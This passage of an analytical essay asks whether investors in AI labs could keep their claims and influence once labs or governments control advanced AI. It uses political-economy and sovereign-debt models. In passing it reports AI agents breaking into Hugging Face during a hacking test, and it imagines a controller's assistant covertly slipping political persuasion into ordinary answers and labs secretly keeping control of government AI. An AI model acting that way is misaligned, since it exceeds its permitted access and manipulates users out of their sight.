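All of this requires AI far more capable than today's. Forethought describes systems that surpass the best human experts in the relevant fields, and robots that can completely replace soldiers and manual workers. As of late 2026, nobody has either. Armies use many drones, but people still command, supply and repair them. A lab that defied a Delaware court this year would still face human judges and deputies.

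### An executive, a board and a government

Executives may be able to escape shareholder control without defying a court. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a private company that builds AGI and sets it to follow the company's governance rules. The chief executive could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or ignore them once the AGI was working.

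The executive could outwit the shareholders without using force. He knows what the models can do and they mostly don't, so he could claim to have only a disappointing model and move the good one elsewhere. MGX could sue if it found out, but it would be less likely to find out as the lab replaced employees with AI, because the people who might have told a journalist or a judge would no longer work there.

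Collusion with the AI's controller would benefit the shareholders he chose to include, at the expense of small shareholders and lenders. He would presumably pick the ones able to cause him trouble, such as a government-owned fund that also controlled his electricity supply. People who ask whether "capital" would keep its power can overlook the possibility that a few owners would keep theirs by helping to cheat the rest.

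Only the third option, ignoring everyone, requires the courts to fail. Forethought says that if none of the three happened, power would rest with the company's largest shareholders. That would be very good for patrons, except at a company like Anthropic, where outside shareholders don't have enough votes to take control.

A company also operates under a government that has far more force. The government can monitor the company and, if it starts to look dangerously powerful, take it over or threaten to. Forethought therefore thinks a private company is less likely than a government project to end up ruling everyone. The difference between the two would be less clear if a lab supplied the AI that ran the government's forces and had secretly kept some control over it, a danger the coup report discusses at length.

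For patrons, the government is both the best protection against a lab and the greatest danger to their claims. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in 2025, shows how the danger might arise. In it, the White House fears losing its lead over China and draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to the leading company. This would raise the leading company's share of the world's compute from 20 percent to 50 percent.

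The Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took. A fund that had backed one of the trailing companies might get a fair price for its chips, but if nobody would then sell it replacements, it would have lost its bargaining power even though the taking was lawful.

### Whether shares would outlast superintelligence

Some people expect shares in AI labs to keep their value through the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and eventually to buy planets or galaxies. Others find this absurd. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares it to writing an ownership claim in crayon on an index card and waving it at the sea.

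Yudkowsky is talking about AI that doesn't obey humans, but much of his criticism also applies to humans who control AI. Property rights are entries in government databases, and people with enough power have often ignored them. An executive with an obedient superintelligence would have no obvious reason to resign just because his board had the legal right to remove him. Great wealth without force to defend it may even attract an attack, as the Aztecs' gold attracted the Spanish. Shareholders couldn't count on a benevolent superintelligence either, because if it cared about everyone's welfare, it would have no particular reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth.

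Those who expect shareholders to keep their power start from how labs instruct their models now. OpenAI, for example, publishes a document on how its models should behave and uses it in training. A sensible document of this kind would require the AI to obey the law and defer to some sort of board. An executive who wanted the AI to obey him instead would have to persuade his safety staff, his shareholders and eventually the government, or else organise a conspiracy that could put him in prison. He might decide not to try, since he would already be one of the richest people in history.

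On this view, an executive in that position couldn't act alone. He would need the support of at least some current officials and business leaders, some of whom are large shareholders. Those people are rich, so they have good reason to preserve a system in which money matters. There might also be very little time to design a new one.

The critics reply that the chief executive helps choose who sits on the board, just as Stalin appointed the officials who later backed him. They add that even if he couldn't use the AI against his own company, the company as a whole might use it against everyone outside. The defenders respond that labs can't even stop their safety researchers from resigning and starting rivals, which suggests that a chief executive's hold over the staff is weak.

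The argument that shareholders will keep their ownership rights is a good one for today's labs, but it depends on researchers who can resign. If AI did the research, there would be far fewer people to conspire with or to expose the conspiracy. The argument is therefore strongest if AI research still needs many people when superintelligence arrives, and weakest if the lab has already automated its own staff, which is roughly what the labs are trying to do.

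In one ending of AI 2027, developers slow down and keep control of their AI, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up in charge of it. The stock market soars, people with the right AI investments become billionaires or trillionaires, and everyone else has enough to live on, though not enough for a Manhattan penthouse. But even the richest investors rank below the committee. Their shares still pay out and their money still buys things, but they can't make the committee do anything.

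The story is fiction and may be wrong about how such a committee would behave. But it shows that the two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since shares could survive, as one side expects, and still carry no power, as the other expects.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi identifies several unstated premises in Trammell and Patel's essay on automated wealth. The essay's remedies for inequality, he says, also require a human government that can tax capital and actually collect the money, and perhaps one that voters still control. If a limited group of people controlled superintelligent AI instead, they would decide what happened next. He guesses that most such groups would give something to everyone else but keep control. Large owners would be among the recipients and could not contest the amount.

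Scott Alexander is more hopeful about governments in an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He thinks a government might insist that AIs obey it over the company that made them, and that in the years before superintelligence, a polite letter from the White House might be enough to make companies agree. Alternatively, there might be so many AI powers that no coalition of them would be strong enough to overthrow the state.

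Ordinary democratic rules and the enforcement of property would then survive. But voters who tolerate billionaires because the economy needs investment might feel differently about immortal billionaires who no longer did anything useful. Alexander thinks voters would pretty likely tax such fortunes, perhaps until everyone was equal. A patron could therefore lose its wealth even if the courts still enforced property rights.

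### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights* gives a reason why the powerful might respect property even if nobody could force them to. It proposes letting AIs that might turn on humans earn wages and own things, so that they have a stake in the legal system. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

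Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, strip Alaskans of all their rights and divide up the money. Alaska couldn't win a war against them. He thinks the biggest thing stopping them is that everybody else would realise they might be next, and would stop working and investing.

The Bolsheviks confiscated factories and land in Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that industrial output then fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war was under way at the time, so the confiscations can't account for the whole decline. Still, Lenin allowed private trade again within a few years.

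Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that a society could take property from unproductive owners alone, and everyone still useful would feel safe. Assadi answered that AIs that are useful today will one day be obsolete and still own property, so they wouldn't want a rule under which the useless lose everything. Even the most capable AIs might have to pay more for the labour of weaker ones frightened by seeing others' property taken.

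Both answers depend on workers who can own property and refuse to work. A human controller whose AIs obeyed him would have no such workers. If he took MGX's shares, his machines wouldn't strike, and they would own nothing they could fear losing. Assadi grants that his proposal would be pointless if people could keep AIs aligned forever, though he expects AIs' values to drift. If the AIs stayed obedient, seizing the shares could frighten only other people, so the argument protects a patron only as far as the controller still needs or fears them.

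Whether higher prices would deter someone who controls advanced AI from seizing property depends on how much he buys from others and how heavily he discounts the future. As an invented example, suppose he could seize property worth 100 units, and he buys B units of goods a year from people who could refuse to sell to him. After the seizure, they charge him 20 percent more to cover the risk of dealing with him. If he discounts the future at a rate r, the higher prices cost him 0.2B/r in today's terms. At a rate of 5 percent, the seizure costs him more than he gains only if B is above 25. At 20 percent, B has to be above 100. If his machines make everything he wants, B is zero and the higher prices cost him nothing.

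Fast growth could therefore weaken the deterrent, because a controller who can earn 20 percent a year cares less about next year's prices. The effect would disappear if his purchases grew quickly too. But automation will probably reduce how much he has to buy from people, so it could both lower B and raise r.

Rival controllers could restrain him even if B were zero. Suppose he owns 1,000 units, some of it in places that another government or lab could reach. If his seizure raised the annual chance of someone taking that property by 1 percentage point, his expected loss in the first year would be about 10 units, as much as he would lose from higher prices if B were 50. Several controllers of similar strength might respect each other's property for this reason. They would have less reason to respect the property of a fund that couldn't retaliate, unless one of them had promised to protect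 it.

A controller can also limit the alarm by choosing his victims carefully. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and other owners did not flee the dollar or the euro in panic. Yet the same governments argued for years about whether to confiscate the money, partly because some officials feared that other countries would move their reserves elsewhere. Assadi's mechanism seems to have worked against confiscation but not against a freeze, which still harmed the owner. Zvi expects that AIs could similarly treat human property differently from AI property, and says this has often happened to groups that had wealth but had lost their power.

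Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one agent becomes so superior that it needs nobody else's cooperation. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without extra chips, at 5 to 10 percent. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion fairly likely, though it may mean a broader kind. People who agree about property and incentives can still disagree about patrons' prospects because they estimate this chance differently.

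Even without such a leap, the argument protects patrons less from a state than from a lab. Assadi points out that a man selling ice cream on the beach is safe from Amazon, though Amazon is vastly better organised than he is. But Amazon doesn't command the police, and if it stole his cart, he could call them. A lab is in the same position as Amazon as long as it doesn't control the government it operates under. A government with automated forces could take the cart with no police to stop it, and would be restrained only by what it still needed from other people.

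A controller who expects to lose power has another reason to leave property alone. A president who must leave office in four years will want the next president to respect his savings, and a chief executive whose fortune is in shares will want courts that protect shareholders after he retires. A ruler who expected loyal machines to keep him in power for life would have much less reason to preserve such protections.

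## What money buys in politics, and when controllers need it

A lab that wants to build a data centre needs political cover from officials long before it has any conflict with its shareholders. Political cover here means permits, a grid connection, government contracts, acceptable regulations, and some assurance that nobody will prosecute the lab's executives or seize its chips. A patron can offer to help with each of these, but money helps much more with some than with others.

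| What the lab needs | What money can do | What knowing the right people can do | What the lab's own AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Pay for surveys, lawyers and a new road for the town | Get a meeting, or a quicker decision | Write the application and compare sites |
| Grid access | Pay for substations, or for turbines on site | Move a project up the queue, if officials control the queue | Shift some work to hours when power is plentiful |
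| Contracts | Cover the losses on a low first bid | Get the lab onto the shortlist | Win on merit, if no rival's model is as good |
| Light regulation | Pay lobbyists and back candidates | Change a draft before anyone publishes it | Make officials afraid of slowing down a technology they want |
| Protection from prosecution or seizure | Pay for a good defence | Settle the matter, if the ruler can ignore the law | Make the state reluctant to harm a supplier it relies on |

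A better model gives a lab little influence over a county planning board deciding whether to approve a gas plant, but much more over a defence ministry that can't find an equally good model elsewhere. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which politicians who want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies their own legal and regulatory sphere. In that scenario, the lab would need no patron to lobby for it, because the government would already be eager to please it.

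Labs have a lot at stake in the meantime. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that AI's computing needs have concentrated capital and given the technology sector a stronger interest in regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve the companies they regulate. Anthropic, with about $900 billion of leases and purchase commitments, would find it harder to move to escape a new rule than a software firm that rents an office would.

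A rich lab can hire its own lobbyists, so a patron who offers only to pay for them isn't offering much. Long friendships with ministers are harder to buy, and a sovereign wealth fund can bring the goodwill of the government that owns it. Money also reaches politicians through campaigns. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch the group Leading the Future with more than $100 million to spend on elections.

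### What the labs could not buy in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding." The companies gave up little in return for a public show of the president's favour.

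A day later, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the investigation had been under way for weeks. Both companies had plenty of money and executives with access to the White House, but neither had stopped the inquiry by then.

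The labs' own AI had also caused some of their trouble. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a member of the president's party, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. A more capable model may make a government more eager to protect a lab, but it can also give officials new reasons to investigate the lab.

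AI companies also have to please state governments. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires them to register from November 2026. A friendly president can't repeal it by himself, and he can't easily make a state or county approve a data centre it doesn't want. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national regulation, which might suit a company that would otherwise face different rules in each state.

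Each of these officials could delay or punish a company that runs a frontier model, even though none of them could run one. As long as officials have that power, a controller has some use for patrons who can influence them.

### Why a ruler's supporters can be cheap

A controller that is a government, or has taken one over, needs supporters more than permits. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. For a directly elected president, S is roughly the number of adults and W is half of that, while for a military junta both may be a few dozen officers.

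The size of a leader's winning coalition (W) affects what kind of reward she offers. Suppose she has $1,000, which could pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, she can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. A leader with a small coalition therefore tends to offer monopolies, contracts and bribes, while one with a large coalition has to offer public goods such as roads and honest courts.

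Supporters are cheap when the coalition is small compared with the pool it comes from. Suppose W is 10 and the leader has $1,000 every year. A challenger could promise to spend the whole $1,000 on ten supporters in his first year, or $100 each. But once in power he will choose his own favourites, and someone who defected to him has only a W/S chance of being among them. Let g be what the leader pays each supporter a year, and δ the value today of a dollar next year. Staying loyal is worth g/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth $100 now plus δ × (W/S) × g/(1 − δ) later. The leader only has to make the two equal, so she pays

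g = $100 × (1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

This leaves out public goods and personal ties, which the full model includes. The table uses a δ of 0.8.

| Selectorate (S) | Chance of a place with the new leader (W/S) | Each of 10 supporters gets | The leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $100 | $0 |
| 20 | 50% | $33 | $667 |
| 100 | 10% | $22 | $783 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $20 | $798 |

In the first row, the leader has nobody else to turn to, so her supporters take everything. Adding ten people who could replace them cuts their pay by two-thirds. Supporters would therefore like the leader to have very few other people to choose from.

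The discount also depends on supporters trusting the leader to keep them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that new leaders with small coalitions are especially easy to overthrow, because supporters don't yet know which of them will keep their places and may defect at the first sign that they won't. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) finds that when supporters are equally unsure about the leader and the challenger, the leader has to offer as much as the challenger does. A controller who had just taken power might therefore be generous to patrons for a while.

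Rewards can also take forms other than money. According to an interview in Fortune (2026), Mexico's presidents repressed an opposition they had long tolerated so that their party's elite would accept reforms that threatened its influence. The repression benefited the elite. A controller could similarly reward a patron by refusing compute to the patron's competitors.

### When AI does the supporters' work

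AI that did the work of officials and soldiers would reduce W, the number of supporters a leader needs. In the example with a selectorate of 100, suppose W falls from 10 to 2. The leader's total spending falls only slightly, from $217 to $203, but each of the remaining two supporters gets $102 instead of $22. With so few people to win over, a challenger could offer each of them $500 in his first year, and the leader has to take that into account.

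Automation could therefore make a few supporters very rich before it made them unnecessary. If those two were the only people who could do what they do, S would also be 2, and they could take the whole $1,000. If AI could replace them too, W would be zero and they would get nothing.

A patron would struggle to be one of a ruler's last two supporters. Rulers want a patron's money largely to pay other people, and a ruler with two supporters and a large income from AI can pay them herself. An engineer who can shut down the machines, or the owner of a power station that the machines can't yet replace, is much more likely to keep a place.

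The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its logic. The theory's founders tested it on many countries in a 2003 book, and the paper *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2006) reran the tests. The book estimated W and S from widely used measures of democracy, so it had to show that W had an effect apart from democracy's. It controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S could not predict, which credits W with everything that W and democracy explain jointly.

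When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy and income in the standard way, most of the important results disappeared. In 2,373 observations of government spending, the estimated effect of W fell from 2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions appeared to go with lower spending. A ruler may still bargain with her supporters roughly as the model describes, but nobody has good grounds for using a country's W and S to predict how its government will treat investors.

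### Investors who never have to make a threat

Governments also give way to investors who haven't asked for anything. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged place in politics because the state depends on private investment. The sociologist Fred Block explained how this could work in a 1977 essay, available from Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Officials need tax revenue and loans, which are harder to raise in a slump, and public support, which falls when people lose their jobs. Private investors largely decide how much economic activity there is. If a policy frightens them, they invest less, and the officials responsible may lose power.

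No investor has to organise this. Each one decides whether to build by looking at taxes, political stability and the prospects for growth. Block calls the sum of these judgements business confidence. Each member of a pact among funds is tempted to break it, but a fund that cancels a factory because of a new tax is only protecting its own money.

Block adds that business confidence is short-sighted. Investors may be scared off by a reform that would benefit them in the long run, and they don't need to understand politics to have this effect. Officials often take a longer view because they have to keep the whole economy going, and they try to encourage investment before anyone complains.

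Governments may be less constrained than this suggests. In 1988 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein found in a formal model that, with the right taxes and transfers, a state could redistribute almost any amount without reducing investment. For example, a machine might cost $100 and bring in $110 a year later. If the state takes half of all income from machines but lets owners deduct the full cost of new ones, the deduction saves the owner $50. The machine then effectively costs $50 and brings in $55 after tax, so the return is still 10 percent and the owner still wants to buy it.

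The trouble comes before the tax starts. If the government announces it for next year, somebody who buys a machine today pays the full $100, with no deduction, and gets back $55. Everyone waits, so investment collapses until the tax starts. In Przeworski and Wallerstein's model, too, policies that would do no harm once in place can reduce investment while people are expecting them.

AI patrons would have this kind of power mainly during the build-out. If investors expected the government to take over the labs in 2030, they would be reluctant to pay for data centres in 2027, and a government that wanted those data centres would have to reassure them. Once the data centres were built and earning enough to pay for their own replacements, the government would have much less need to reassure investors.

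Business also loses many political fights, which is a problem for any theory that gives it a veto. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, says that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile those defeats with the state's supposed dependence on capital. Duck of Minerva's *The Structural Power of Business* reports that David Vogel and others similarly criticized Lindblom for relying too heavily on structure. Governments can play companies off against each other, and a company's threat to leave is weak if it can't move its factory.

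### A state that lives on AI revenue

Some writers on AI think that governments could stop depending on their populations altogether. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals often treat their citizens worse than poorer countries do. They argue that powerful institutions look after people because people produce income and can threaten the institution's hold on power. A government that taxes workers gains from schools, hospitals and fair courts, because healthy and educated people earn more. If AI did nearly all the work, the government would collect its taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, and better schools would bring in no extra revenue.

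Some historical evidence supports the argument. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers shared power. They needed large armies of willing citizens, money for expensive wars and, as industry grew, educated workers. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. A ruler with automated factories and an automated army would need none of these from the public.

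*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) also makes the comparison with oil states. It describes how a state that doesn't tax its citizens hears less from them and can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of the army and the social elite. The comparison is therefore less gloomy for a patron than for an ordinary citizen, because oil states often pay powerful families very well while neglecting many other people.

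Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain why such governments last. A ruler who fears revolution can improve people's lives or make it harder for them to organise, for example by restricting the press and public meetings. Restrictions also damage the economy, because people who can't communicate freely do business less well. A ruler who lives on taxes loses income as a result, while one with oil or foreign aid mostly doesn't. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that leaders survive best when they have a small coalition and income from sources like oil or aid. Revenue from fully automated companies would have much the same effect, because the machines would keep working under such restrictions.

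But relying on oil doesn't fully determine how an autocrat spends the money. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both autocracies, and between 1995 and 2014 they earned roughly similar amounts from natural resources, a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small circle kept most of the wealth.

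### Whether governments would depend on controllers instead

If a few labs paid most of a country's taxes, its government would worry less about investors in general and more about those labs. Suppose three labs of equal size supply 80 percent of the revenue. The government would lose 2 percent of its revenue if a slump cut everyone else's payments by a tenth, but about 27 percent if one lab moved abroad.

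Carvalho goes further and imagines AI companies cutting off access to critical systems, which would work like a national strike. The veto that Block attributed to investors as a group would then belong to whoever could switch off the models. Ordinary shareholders in those companies would not share that veto.

The government would also have power over the labs. Three companies are much easier to tax or threaten than ten million workers, and as long as the police obey the government, it could send them to the data centres of a lab that threatened to shut down the country. In Carvalho's scenario, security concerns pull the biggest companies into partnership with the state, so the controller and the government could become hard to tell apart. Patrons would then lose much of their chance to play one off against the other.

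AI revenue is less secure than oil revenue because chips lose value quickly, while oil can be left in the ground and sold later. If AI hardware lost 30 percent of its value a year, the figure Albrecht suggested, a government that scared off all new investment would have chips worth about half their original price after two years. Outside investors therefore keep bargaining power over the government as long as the labs need their money to buy new chips. They lose it if the labs can pay for the chips out of revenue.

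Because data centres can't be moved, owning them could also change what patrons want from politics. In research that von Knebel reviews, owners of capital find democracy easier to accept when they can move their wealth, because voters can't tax it very heavily without driving it away. Owners of oil wells can't move them, so they have more reason to support an authoritarian ruler who will protect them from voters. A patron whose fortune was in power stations and data centres might reason the same way, and would then be asking the controller for political cover instead of providing it.

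### Whether AI could replace paid campaigns

Controllers who face elections still need votes, and rich people have long made politicians need them by paying for campaigns. AI could make politicians need rich donors less if it persuaded voters more cheaply than canvassers and advertisements do. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

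The donations are the more impressive result, because telling a researcher you have changed your mind costs nothing. But giving to a cause is different from changing your vote. Voters also hear from the other side, and may forget the conversation by election day. People in a study have agreed to take part, while most voters would close the chat window.

Getting voters' attention could become the main expense of persuading them. Suppose a canvasser costs $20 per conversation and changes one vote per hundred conversations, so each vote costs $2,000. Suppose an AI changes three votes per hundred conversations, and each conversation costs 10 cents to run and $6 to get the voter to talk. Each vote then costs about $203, nearly all of it spent on attention. If rival campaigns bid the price of attention up to $30, each vote costs about $1,000 and a rich patron is useful again. The rival campaigns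 would also reverse some of each other's gains.

*Polarization by Design* (2025) models groups that need public support for their policies and must pay to change people's minds. When persuasion gets cheaper, they change opinion faster. With two competing groups, the one in the majority tries to build a consensus, while the one at a disadvantage does better by dividing the public. Cheap persuasion can therefore strengthen whoever is already ahead without making everybody agree. The model describes these groups' incentives but can't show how well AI would persuade people.

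A controller whose AI assistant talks to millions of voters every day wouldn't have to buy their attention. The controller could have the assistant slip political advice into answers about recipes or tax forms, although users might leave if they noticed, and an employee might tell a newspaper. A controller without that reach would still need someone else's platform. A patron who owned a large social network could charge such a controller a high price for access to the network's users, at least until most of them got their news from the controller's assistant.

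## Why a promise to repay patrons may fail after power has shifted

A company that wants to mine copper abroad can ask for generous terms before it spends anything, because it could take its money to another country and the government may have nobody who knows how to run a mine. Once the company has dug the shafts and built the railway, it can't take them away, and the government can raise the company's taxes or seize the mine.

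The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. The deal favours the investor until it has spent its money, and the other side afterwards. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes the investor's assets as becoming hostages. The danger grows if the mine earns more than anyone expected, because the government sees large profits leaving the country. By then local firms may also have learned to do the work.

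Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other can then take some or all of the return. Companies often deal with this by merging, writing detailed contracts or relying on a long relationship. Shotts (2015) notes that these remedies are hard to use against a government, because it has so much power and its leaders may care little about the distant future.

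Vernon's theory fits some industries much better than others. In *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, Hajzler (2011) reports that governments have expropriated foreign mines and oil wells more often than those industries' share of investment would suggest. Bargains with foreign manufacturers usually lasted. In Mexico, the government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they were trying to enter the market. Its power declined once local suppliers and dealers depended on them, and the government still wanted more technology from them.

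### How far a data centre resembles a mine

A data centre is expensive and hard to move, so whoever controls the land can use it as leverage against the investor. But its chips soon need replacing, so the investor's position is closer to that of the carmakers in Mexico, at least until the controller can pay for new chips or make them itself.

A trained model is a riskier investment for a patron than a mine. Once training ends, the patron's money has gone on electricity and computer time, and the result is a set of files that the patron can't physically secure, because the lab can copy them to another building. But today's models go out of date within months, so the lab soon has to raise money for the next one. If a model earned enough to pay for its own successor, the lab would no longer depend on patrons for that money.

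AI could be worse for patrons than anything in Vernon's theory because it might make its controller much better at resisting creditors, which a copper mine doesn't do for its host government. A controller that broke its word would lose the cooperation of employees, suppliers and police, but advanced AI might replace them.

### Why patrons may pay anyway

Suppose a patron pays a controller 10 now, and the controller promises to pay 30 later. The controller will then pay no more than it would lose by refusing. If it would lose 40, the patron gets the full 30. If AI has cut that loss to 5, the patron gets only 5 and loses half of what it paid.

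Let p be the chance that refusal will still cost 40. The patron expects to receive 30p + 5(1 − p), which equals 10 when p is 0.2. So a patron that thinks AI will probably strip it of its leverage can still expect to break even. If p is 0.5, it expects 17.5. If it could turn its 10 into 12 elsewhere, p would have to be at least 0.28.

The break-even chance depends heavily on what the patron can salvage in the bad case.

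| Cost of refusal if AI has freed the controller | What the patron then gets | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 8 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% |

A patron may have much more at stake than the 10. Suppose twenty patrons are each considering this investment, and each also owns older claims worth 100, which would be worth only 20 if AI freed the controller. If all twenty invest, the chance that AI frees the controller is 50 percent. Each patron who stays out lowers that chance by one percentage point. Staying out would save a patron 0.8 of its older wealth on average but cost it an expected profit of 7.5, so they all invest. Compared with nobody investing, each patron gains an expected profit of 7.5 but loses an average of 16 from its older wealth.

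The patrons would do better to agree to stay out, but the agreement would be hard to keep because a patron who broke it and invested alone would expect a profit of about 12. Some investors also plan to sell before the promise falls due, so they only need to find a buyer who is still optimistic.

The controller can also suffer if it can't make a believable promise. If patrons think p is 0.1, they expect only 7.5 and won't pay 10, even if the controller intends to repay them. The controller might then want to give them a way to hurt it later, because they would invest if it were sure to lose at least 10 by refusing to repay. Patrons therefore have the best chance of getting safeguards while the controller still needs their money.

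### Lending to borrowers whom no court can force to pay

Banks have long lent to foreign governments, which can often ignore a court. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) explains that creditors could do little when a government refused to pay. Courts often wouldn't hear the case, and the creditor's own government was unlikely to send soldiers. At the end of 1935, Latin American borrowers were in default on interest for 77 percent of the dollar loans that Americans held.

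Eaton and Gersovitz argue that governments repay mainly because they want to borrow again. A country whose crops sometimes fail can borrow in bad years and repay in good ones. If it refuses to repay, lenders may shut it out, and it will have to get through the next crop failure without loans. The gain from refusing rises with the size of the debt, so lenders cap the debt at the point where that gain would equal the loss from being shut out.

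Suppose access to credit is worth b a year to a borrower that discounts the future at a rate r, and each year there is a chance q that it stops needing credit for good. Losing access then costs it

b(1 − q)/(r + q)

Suppose access to credit is worth 2 per period to a borrower with a discount rate of 10 percent. If the borrower will always need credit, it loses 20 by defaulting, so lenders can safely let it owe up to 20. If it has a 10 percent chance each period of no longer needing credit, the limit falls to 9. If the chance is 30 percent, the limit is 3.5.

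A lab trying to fund itself is trying to raise q. Eaton and Gersovitz say that rational lenders would never lend to a country they knew would eventually stop borrowing for good, because it would default as soon as its repayments exceeded its new loans. They also think fast-growing countries may have less reason to repay, since they may not expect to borrow again. Charging a defaulter more interest on its next loan doesn't deter default, because a borrower that doesn't plan to repay doesn't care about the rate.

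Bulow and Rogoff (1988) go further in *Sovereign Debt*, arguing that even a borrower that will keep having bad years has no reason to protect its reputation for repaying loans if it can save. Suppose a lab borrows 10 in every bad year and repays 11 in every good year. Then, in a good year, it refuses to repay, deposits 10 in a bank at the same 10 percent interest, and spends the other 1. In the next bad year, it withdraws 11 instead of borrowing 10. If it keeps doing this, it is better off by 1 every year and never needs to borrow again.

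Bulow and Rogoff's proof also covers borrowers who don't know when bad years will come, since they can buy insurance by paying in advance. Lenders would foresee default and refuse to lend on reputation alone. Bulow and Rogoff conclude that lending requires direct sanctions, such as seizing the borrower's foreign assets or obstructing its trade. The borrower can then owe no more than those sanctions would cost it.

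Interest rates matter to this argument because, at a rate of zero, the lab in the example would gain nothing by switching from loans to savings. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2016) show that whether reputation can support borrowing depends on how the interest rate compares with the economy's growth rate. Bulow and Rogoff accept that a default could damage other relationships, for example by setting off a trade war. Creditors would then be relying on the value of the trade, and could safely lend only a little if it was worth little.

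In Eaton and Gersovitz's account, a lab that no longer needs new money has lost its reason to repay its lenders. On Bulow and Rogoff's argument, it could lose that reason earlier, once it had saved enough to cover its bad years. Anthropic already has more than $100 billion in cash. It pays its debts partly because courts could seize that money, so the theories apply to it only if courts lose the power to do so. A controller expecting that might prefer to save in forms that creditors couldn't reach, such as chips on land it guarded itself.

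The controller might pay less than 5 in the bad case. If the patron would gain nothing by carrying out its threat, the two sides might settle on 2.5, as in Nash's bargaining solution. Bulow and Rogoff, in *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, treat lending to governments as a series of such settlements, in which everyone knows they may have to renegotiate today's deal too.

### Paying in stages

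If a patron pays in instalments, a controller that breaks the deal early doesn't receive the remaining payments. Suppose the patron pays its 10 in five equal parts. If the controller stops cooperating after the third, the patron loses 6 instead of 10. But a controller that planned to cheat would wait for the fifth payment.

Instalments protect the patron better if the returns also come in stages. If the controller had to pay 6 on each instalment of 2 before it received the next, the patron would never have more than 2 at risk. Few labs could accept this for a training run, which earns nothing until it has produced a model. Staged repayment would be easier for a series of data centres, because each could start earning while builders worked on the next.

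The controller can get around staged payment by getting the remaining money elsewhere, perhaps from its own revenue. It could also hide how capable its AI has become until the last instalment arrives.

### Owning the chips and the power

In May 2026 SpaceX leased Anthropic a data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia processors. Elon Musk then wrote that SpaceX could take the machines back if Anthropic's AI did anything to harm humanity. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the press release didn't mention this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short lease and might need the machines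 back.

The owner's right to withdraw weakened as the deal grew. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that, as of June, either side could have given notice from about August. Under the terms Anthropic disclosed in the autumn, neither side could cancel one agreement before January 2027 or the other before March 2027. By then Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

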